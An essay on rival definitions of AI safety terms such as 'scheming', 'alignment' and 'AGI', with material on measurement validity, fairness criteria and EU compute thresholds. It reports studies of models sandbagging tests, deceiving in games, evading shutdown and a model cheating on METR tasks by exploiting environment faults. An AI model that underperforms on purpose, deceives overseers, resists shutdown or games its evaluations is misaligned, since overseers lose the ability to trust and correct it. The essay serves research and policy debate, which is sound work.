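# One definition or several for AI safety concepts

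## Why do AI safety terms have rival definitions, and what are the three responses?

AI safety researchers describe AI systems with words such as "deceptive", "aligned", "goal-directed" and "generally intelligent". They use these words to report experiments, and regulators need similar terms to decide which systems a rule covers. Many of the words have no single agreed definition, so two careful people can read the same record of a model's behaviour, apply different reasonable definitions and reach opposite conclusions. Researchers and regulators could respond by picking one definition and making everybody use it, by working out a better one, or by keeping several and labelling them. Which response makes sense depends on why the definitions differ, and the word "scheming" illustrates most of the reasons.

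### One definition of "scheming", three readings

On paper, "scheming" has a settled meaning. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They mean that the system has objectives that differ from those its developers intended, hides them from human oversight, and carries out multi-step plans where a simpler system would only react. They deliberately made the definition broad enough to also cover scheming that first arises after training, while people are using the model.

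*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critical review from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that researchers who share this definition make different assumptions about what satisfies it. Some count harmful behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, that a model produces because somebody told it to (the instructed reading). Others require that nobody directly ordered the harmful act, and that the model took it up while pursuing a goal the prompt specified only obliquely (the oblique reading). Still others look for behaviour that nobody directly prompted or gave the model an incentive to produce (the unprompted reading), which would suggest that the tendency belongs to the model itself.

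"Sandbagging" means strategic underperformance on a test. As Summerfield and colleagues describe one experiment on it, van der Weij and colleagues gave a model standing instructions to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered in a control condition with ordinary instructions. Nobody disputes the data, but whether they are evidence of scheming depends on the definition. They are evidence on the instructed reading, because the model selectively hid an ability from a tester. The unprompted reading doesn't count them as evidence, because one would expect the same result if models tend to follow instructions.

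In another sandbagging experiment, Meinke and colleagues told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The oblique reading covers this case because nobody told the model to give wrong answers, but the unprompted reading doesn't, because the experimenters supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

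*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tests language models in strategic games against one another, both with and without adversarial prompts. When told to scheme, all the models succeeded at high rates, and two succeeded almost every time. Without an adversarial prompt, every model in one of the games still chose deception over confession in 100% of cases. This nearly fits the definition of scheming as unprompted behaviour, but games have built-in incentives, and a strict reader could require deception without any.

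The three readings nest, more or less: anyone who accepts instructed deception as scheming will accept the unprompted kind too. So the quarrel is over where the class ends, and it matters because the risks differ. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model which can scheme but has no tendency to do so poses a risk of a different order, since people can tell a compliant model what to do. (This is fair as far as it goes. It assumes that the person giving the orders means well.)

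### Disposition terms and operational definitions

"Scheming" is a disposition term, a word for how a system tends to behave under given conditions. "Soluble" is another: a dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give a general form for claims about character traits, in which people who have the trait will, in situation X, act in manner Y, with a stated probability. Calling a model a schemer makes a claim of this form, and the three readings differ mostly in how they define X. The situation may contain an order, or a goal and a hint, or neither. Researchers studying language models have to specify X. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, current models produce no behaviour until queried, so the researcher has to define evidence of scheming as a relation between the query and the response.

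An operational definition gives a procedure for finding out whether, or how far, a term applies. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, which anyone can measure with a clock. An operational definition of scheming might specify two hundred scenarios, the exact prompts, and a rule for counting the transcripts in which the model misreports what it did.

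The physicist Percy Bridgman took this idea about as far as it can go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his view partly to his laboratory work, in which he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges failed, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. Another source was Einstein's observation that calling two distant events "simultaneous" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to check. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman held that these two procedures define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. He accepted that physicists could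 call both "length" as long as the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

Taken literally, Bridgman's doctrine creates a new concept whenever the measurement procedure changes. Bridgman himself wondered whether someone measuring a moving street car with a metre stick should run and jump on from behind or let the car pick them up in front, since any such detail might matter. A test of an AI model has many such details, including the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the available tools and the grader who reads the transcripts. Under Bridgman's rule, changing any one of them creates a new concept of scheming. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an unmanageable number of concepts and no unified account of anything.

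Donald Gillies, another philosopher, objected that if a test defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the test is any good. A scheming test would measure scheming only because "scheming" meant whatever the test measured. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context.

### A test as evidence

Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and they responded by treating test scores as evidence for a concept rather than as its definition. Cronbach and Meehl call what a test is meant to measure a construct, a postulated attribute that is assumed to show up in test performance. In AI evaluation, it is called the target concept. For example, someone who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not equate it with hours since feeding, because that measure leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Validity is the degree to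 which a test supports the conclusions people draw from its scores about the target concept.

Their worked example starts with a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, so the investigator looks for more evidence. Suppose scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

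Summerfield and colleagues propose the same kind of check for AI. In some experiments, a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes evades the shutdown. They suggest a harmless version in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown experiment has probably measured how models handle contradictory instructions.

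Validity on this view comes in degrees, and sometimes one can estimate it roughly. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as unrelated to knowledge. If scores correlate at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of their reliable variation (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If they also correlate at .60 with a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36 per cent (.60 squared). The relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent, and further studies can narrow the range.

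This also answers Bridgman's view that each measurement procedure defines a separate concept. Two different procedures measure the same thing if a well-supported theory links both to one construct. Physicists use the same concept of temperature for the sun and for a gas in a room, though no single instrument could measure both.

AI testing has adopted the vocabulary of measurement faster than the practice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

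### Three sources of disagreement

Evidence of validity only persuades people who have the same construct in mind. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, person A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while person B also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it doesn't. The word "scheming" likewise stands for different things when one researcher means instructed scheming and another means unprompted scheming.

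The word "misaligned", which is part of the definition of scheming, also has rival definitions. Balesni and colleagues measure misalignment against what the developers intended. Summerfield and colleagues mention social norms, laws and whatever the researchers consider undesirable. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, refer to the intentions or interests of developers or deployers, and their list of behaviours adds the user's intentions and company policy. More experiments cannot end a disagreement of this kind, because the researchers mean different things by the word and have not yet contradicted each other.

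People may also agree on what a term means but test for it differently. Most evidence on scheming comes from staged scenarios. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead collected posts on X that showed conversations with AI systems, and had a language model score them out of nine. They counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored five or more. They chose this method partly because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Their method has weaknesses too, since screenshots can be faked and users can misread what they see. Evidence can, at least in principle, settle which method better tracks the tendency to scheme. Even with a shared scoring guide, experts still disagree to some extent. Two who scored the same 52 posts reached an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

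A difference in how a concept is tested can easily become a difference in what it means without anyone noticing. For example, the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", which includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so quoting the figure as a count of scheming changes the definition.

Finally, people can agree on the meaning and the test and still disagree, because they want the word for different purposes or weigh mistakes differently. The incident study itself had good reason to use two standards. Its first filter was instructed to let borderline posts through, because a missed case could not be recovered later. The model that did the final scoring was instructed to choose the lower score in unclear cases, because a false alarm would end up in the published count.

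The same conflict arises between people. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should accept almost any sign of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They reply that the stakes must not affect how researchers interpret the evidence. They are surely right about that, but how much evidence should trigger a precaution is a separate question. It depends on how much worse it is to miss a schemer than to raise a false alarm, which no fact about a model determines.

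Actual disputes, including those over "alignment" and "artificial general intelligence", tend to mix all of this together.

### Three responses

The most direct response is to stipulate a definition, deciding what a term will mean for a stated purpose without claiming that this is its true meaning. In the version that matters most for AI safety, someone with the authority to do so picks one operational definition and usually a threshold, the value at which a duty, a safeguard or a decision comes into force. A regulator might decide that, for the purposes of a licence, a model "schemes" if it misreports its actions in more than a certain share of a named set of scenarios. This keeps Bridgman's emphasis on procedure but not his view that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the whole world can agree to define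 length by a standard metre and still mean much more by "length" than that. Stipulation is meant to make assessments predictable, so that different testers reach the same verdict, this year's scores are comparable with last year's, and a company knows in advance what will count against it.

A more ambitious response is explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague term with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. It is part of conceptual engineering, the wider project of assessing and improving concepts for a purpose, whereas conceptual analysis only describes how people use them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. The height of a mercury column roughly matched the feeling, but observers agreed better about the column, and melting points were more regular when measured with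 it. By the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, touch had gone from being the only standard to a side issue. Explication promises a definition that people can correct in the light of evidence and around which results can accumulate. For scheming, Summerfield and colleagues recommend varying how direct, conflicting or ambiguous a model's instructions are, and measuring how often harmful behaviour follows. Such work might produce a more exact term.

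Deliberate pluralism means keeping several definitions of one term on purpose, each labelled and tied to a use. Bridgman's demand for a separate name for each set of operations supports the labelling, but not the tie to a use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do something similar on a small scale, reserving "scheming" for covert misalignment and monitoring the wider "scheming-related" class for early signs of it. Rival definitions of scheming already coexist, but a pluralist would not let anyone use the word without a qualifier. A paper would have to specify whether the scheming was instructed, oblique or unprompted, and state what the finding was for. Pluralism is meant to let everyone keep the distinctions their work depends on. For example, a model that fails a test because its instructions require it would be described differently from one that does so unasked, and a safety team could respond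 to each accordingly.

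## When does the choice of definition change the verdict?

Choosing among these responses matters only if rival definitions give different verdicts on actual systems, and sometimes they don't. How much the verdicts differ depends on how the definitions are related. Two definitions may be different ways of scoring one quantity, or they may measure different quantities that share a name. Some definitions conflict, so that no system can meet them all, while others look nothing alike but are equivalent.

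### Scoring the same runs three ways

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

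Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a method that the task rules out. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gives an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

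Each rule has a reasonable case. Calling the run a failure makes sense because a model that reached the right result by a forbidden route didn't complete the task as set. But the same model might also have been able to complete the task without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut takes some skill too. Discarding the run is neutral only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs will overstate its ability.

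METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far above the 16 hours beyond which it considers estimates unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so rescoring a few runs on the longest tasks can change the result substantially. Each confidence interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule but not the choice of rule, so someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would have no reason to suspect that another rule gives 270.

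The choice of definition changes a yes-or-no verdict only if the threshold falls between the scores the definitions produce. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Going by the point estimates, Sol ranks below it under METR's standard rule and far above it if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule did not affect a more consequential verdict. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR didn't need a reliable time horizon for this conclusion because it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

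The choice of definition can also matter less than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR later examined internal data at Anthropic to see how much faster the company was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one. Anthropic's published technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. METR attributed the difference to having included models that Anthropic had not yet released. But the 95 per cent interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are not precise enough to show whether the pace exceeded a threshold set between 1.7 and 1.9.

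### One model in two harnesses

Testers also have to choose a harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent in one and 99.9 per cent in the other.

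The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve each game, but it has to choose what to keep in visible notes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

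These features mattered more than how hard the model thought. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100. (ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between scores mean little. This one isn't small.)

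In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for the more generous arrangement. It reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products, so it argues that testing with them on better reflects real use. The company has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its argument.

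ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and because it wants to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. When it launched the benchmark, it also argued that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a known environment and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. This is good evidence against harnesses tailored to particular games, but weak evidence against retaining a model's reasoning, which isn't tailored to any game.

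The argument from comparability is better, though not decisive. If each company uses its own memory features, a gap between two scores reflects the features as well as the models. But a uniform interface can also handicap one model more than another if one learned in training to rely on reasoning that the interface discards.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result separately, and its testing policy describes the two harnesses as measuring different things. This seems right, since one score shows what a model can do with very little help and the other shows what it can do with its developer's memory features. Comparisons can mislead when the scores aren't labelled. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider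 Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra does much better than Sol on either comparison, but only the Provider Adapter result supports the claim that AI has more or less solved the benchmark.

### Three things called alignment

People would disagree about "alignment" even if they scored every test the same way, because they are not trying to measure the same thing. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort definitions of AI alignment by what has to be aligned and what it has to be aligned with, and find three ideals.

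Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, with its developers' intentions as the standard, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Social Judiciousness applies an outside standard to a deployed system in its social setting. Under this definition, a system is misaligned if it creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance is mainly about highly capable future systems. Here, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, whatever its developers asked for.

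A recommender system whose developers want as many clicks as possible might deliver them but leave its users addicted or polarised. It would be aligned under Task Reliability but misaligned under Social Judiciousness. People using these two definitions could agree on all the facts about the system and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

Jha and colleagues also make the bolder claim that work towards one ideal can set back another. One of their examples is reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Researchers who worry about misinformation want this work done, but those who worry about a takeover may object unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes models more competent. A model with bad aims and a better grasp of its situation could scheme more effectively against its overseers or deliberately underperform on tests. Another example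 is the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. Training a model to keep this reasoning free of anything objectionable looks like progress on Task Reliability but may teach the model to hide its intentions.

The recommender is a better example than hallucination of a verdict that depends on the definition. On the takeover definition, a system is misaligned because of what it optimises for, and making it more accurate doesn't necessarily change that. Greater accuracy would make a misaligned system more dangerous, which is a good reason to reconsider one's priorities, but it wouldn't make an aligned system misaligned.

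Jha and colleagues argue that such conflicts rule out any single ideal of alignment, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. But people manage this kind of conflict all the time. When a drug helps the heart but harms the kidneys, for example, doctors weigh both effects under one concept of health. If the conflicts are real, they do show that no single measurement can stand in for all three ideals.

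How common these conflicts are is an open question. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, look good or at least harmless from all three points of view. They do not measure how often the conflicts occur, but they propose that researchers find out how often work that reduces hallucination also increases abilities relevant to scheming.

### One claim about AGI, six kinds of definition

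Definitions of AGI differ in a similar way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several of them to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording of the claim is Aguilera Briones's reconstruction of an argument that often came up between 2023 and 2025. The paper sorts definitions into families by what they count as achieving AGI. Five families measure something, and a sixth position rejects the idea of a single shared definition.

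| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Doing better than humans on cognitive tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace labour broadly |
| Capability ontology | A high enough place on a scale of depth and breadth | No: Google DeepMind's scale put the systems at "Emerging", the first rung |
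| Psychometric parity | Matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability | No: the systems had critical weaknesses, notably in long-term memory |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No: the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition scored 24% |
| Deflationary position | Nothing, since it sets no threshold | No yes-or-no answer |

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which has two meanings here. Under a performance definition, a system has to beat this adult on some set of tasks. A system that does so can still fail the psychometric definition, which draws on a theory of human cognitive abilities and requires the system to match the adult in every area, so excelling in one area cannot make up for a serious weakness in another.

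Aguilera Briones also grades the families on how well they would serve for a public ruling. The five criteria are whether a definition yields a usable test, requires breadth, makes clear whether the system must act autonomously, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps its meaning over time. The performance family does worst, with a partial mark for testability and low marks for everything else. Its main weakness is that whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the systems do well. Aguilera Briones accepts that this doesn't make the claim false, but nobody can settle it until someone specifies the tasks.

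A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system has met it, who stands to gain from the verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal the result. The audit gives no score, because an author with an interest in the outcome may still have written a good definition.

Aguilera Briones's most striking case is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to public reporting, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The companies didn't explain the changes, and Aguilera Briones doesn't guess at their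 motives. Even so, valuable rights once depended on the meaning of "AGI", and one of the parties decided whether the term applied.

The framework has had no independent test. One person chose the definitions, reconstructed the claim and assigned every grade, and no second rater has checked the grades. Aguilera Briones regrouped the definitions and found the same split, but concedes that this was not an independent check.

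The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. The 24 per cent figure comes from an earlier ARC benchmark, and ARC Prize has since found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels in the Provider Adapter harness. That row of the table needs to be redone. The answer might not change, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition, since the ARC-AGI-3 games have a narrow scope and fixed rules.

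The central result holds despite these problems, because it requires only two definitions that lead to different verdicts on the same system. But the disagreement may shrink as systems improve. A system that was capable and cheap enough would satisfy all five measuring families, and a very weak one would satisfy none, so the choice among them matters most for systems in between. The readings of "scheming" likewise lead to the same verdict on a model that deceives people unprompted.

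### Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Some definitions conflict even when the system improves. Courts in the United States use statistical instruments such as COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, and that an imperfect instrument generally cannot meet both definitions of fairness.

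Her argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the instrument rates high-risk. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Northpointe's criterion requires equal PPV across groups. The criterion behind ProPublica's complaint requires equal error rates, meaning equal FPR and TPR.

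The four quantities are tied together. In a group of N people, the instrument correctly flags p × TPR × N of them. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

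If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not. The false positive rates must then differ, unless the instrument never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a single reoffender. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group and with PPV and TPR both at 0.8:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
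| Reoffenders flagged as high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged as high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one as their counterpart in group B. This gap can be removed only by making the instrument worse on another measure. If group A's false positive rate were lowered to 5 per cent with the same PPV, the instrument would identify only 20 per cent of reoffenders in group A, against 80 per cent in group B. If both groups instead had a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a TPR of 0.8, half of the high-risk ratings in group B would be wrong (160 of 320).

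In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and TPR were equal across the two groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also flagged a higher share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "high-risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off they preferred.

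Both sides calculated correctly from the same records, so more data would not have settled whether COMPAS was fair. The choice between their criteria depends partly on what happens to people rated high-risk. If they get longer sentences, a false positive seriously harms someone who would not have reoffended. If they get extra support, as some risk assessments intend, a false positive may even benefit that person. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so an instrument can satisfy a statistical criterion and still cause unjust harm.

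The same arithmetic applies to a detector that flags deceptive behaviour in two groups of AI models, if deception is more common in one group than the other.

### Definitions that agree on every case

Computability is a case where the choice of definition changes no verdict. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to define exactly which functions on the whole numbers a person could calculate by following a fixed mechanical procedure. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations for deriving a function's values step by step. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The three definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they cover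 exactly the same functions.

Proofs of this kind work by translation. One can write equations that describe each step of a Turing machine and so define the same function. One can also build a machine that takes the equations and works through the possible derivations until it reaches the value. Any function computable under one definition is therefore computable under the other. Negative results carry over too. No Turing machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, so no system of equations can either.

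A mathematician can therefore use whichever definition makes a proof easiest. But the equivalence covers only which functions are computable, not how many steps a computation takes, so anyone who studies speed still has to specify the machine. It also doesn't prove that the definitions capture the informal idea of mechanical calculation, since all three could miss it in the same way. Church's proposal did not convince Gödel, but Turing's analysis of how a person calculates with pencil and paper did.

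Nobody can prove this kind of equivalence for terms such as "deceptive" or "aligned" while their definitions are so loose. Researchers can usually show only that two measures have agreed so far, for a particular purpose. METR finds very similar trends in the 50 and 80 per cent time horizons, so anyone who only wants to know how fast the horizon is growing can use either. Such agreement can end when a new model behaves differently. METR's three ways of scoring cheating give the same time horizon for any model that never cheats, but the choice among them mattered for Sol because it cheated so often.

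## What does a regulator gain by fixing one test?

A regulator has to decide which AI models a duty covers even while researchers disagree about what makes a model capable or dangerous. If it chooses one test and announces it in advance, every company can apply the same test to its own models and work out whether they are covered, ideally before it has spent much money. The test has to pick out roughly the right models at a bearable cost, but it doesn't have to capture everything people mean by "dangerous".

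The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, fixes one test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The parts of a stipulated test

Anyone who stipulates a test has to settle six things. The Act's rule for the most advanced general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) settles them as follows, according mostly to *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission's research service.

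| Part | What it settles | The EU's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | What the regulator cares about | "High-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models and so may pose systemic risk |
| Proxy | What people measure instead | Training compute |
| Measuring procedure | How they arrive at a figure | Adding up the floating-point operations used across training |
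| Threshold | Where the duties begin | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Consequence | What the developer must then do | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
| Power to amend | Who may change the test | The Commission |

"Systemic risk" means, roughly, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that models above the compute threshold pose such a risk, so the duties begin without anyone having to prove it, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Because the Act separates the risk from the proxy used to identify it, the regulator can admit that compute is an imperfect guide to danger without undermining the rule. People can also dispute one part of the rule while accepting the others. For example, they may agree that compute is a good proxy but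 disagree about which operations to count.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text give a good estimate of how many operations it takes to train a language model.

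For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to predict what comes next, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. With N parameters and D training tokens, total compute C is therefore about

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

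Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold. The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation, and it needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. But the estimate would have to be almost four times too high for Llama to fall below the threshold.

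One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed, and more in practice because chips rarely do. The two methods use different records, so a regulator can check one against the other. Erben and colleagues list this comparison as one way to verify what a company declares.

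Agreeing on which operations belong in the total is harder. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then improve it with fine-tuning and other methods. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and another 14 per cent of that for fine-tuning. The total is about 1.03 × 10²⁵, so the model is above the line by the EU's count but below it if only pre-training is included.

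Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance used that measure. Other companies also often fine-tune the same model many times, and each version would need a new calculation. They considered fine-tuning compute too small to matter much, since it is usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14 per cent. But they accept that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, adding post-training operations to the total hardly helps, because a small amount of computation can greatly increase a model's ability.

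Their point about size also holds less well now. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, wrote a year later that newer training methods had blurred the boundary between pre-training and what follows. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the released model, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. This seems the safer default, because a company could not lower its total by moving work to a later stage of training. But it requires better records, and few companies publish how they divide compute between stages.

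### Why compute makes a good first filter

Heim and Koessler favor compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Developers have good reason to do so, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. With this early estimate, a regulator can require protection against theft during training. A test of what the model can do would come too late for that, because it needs a finished model.

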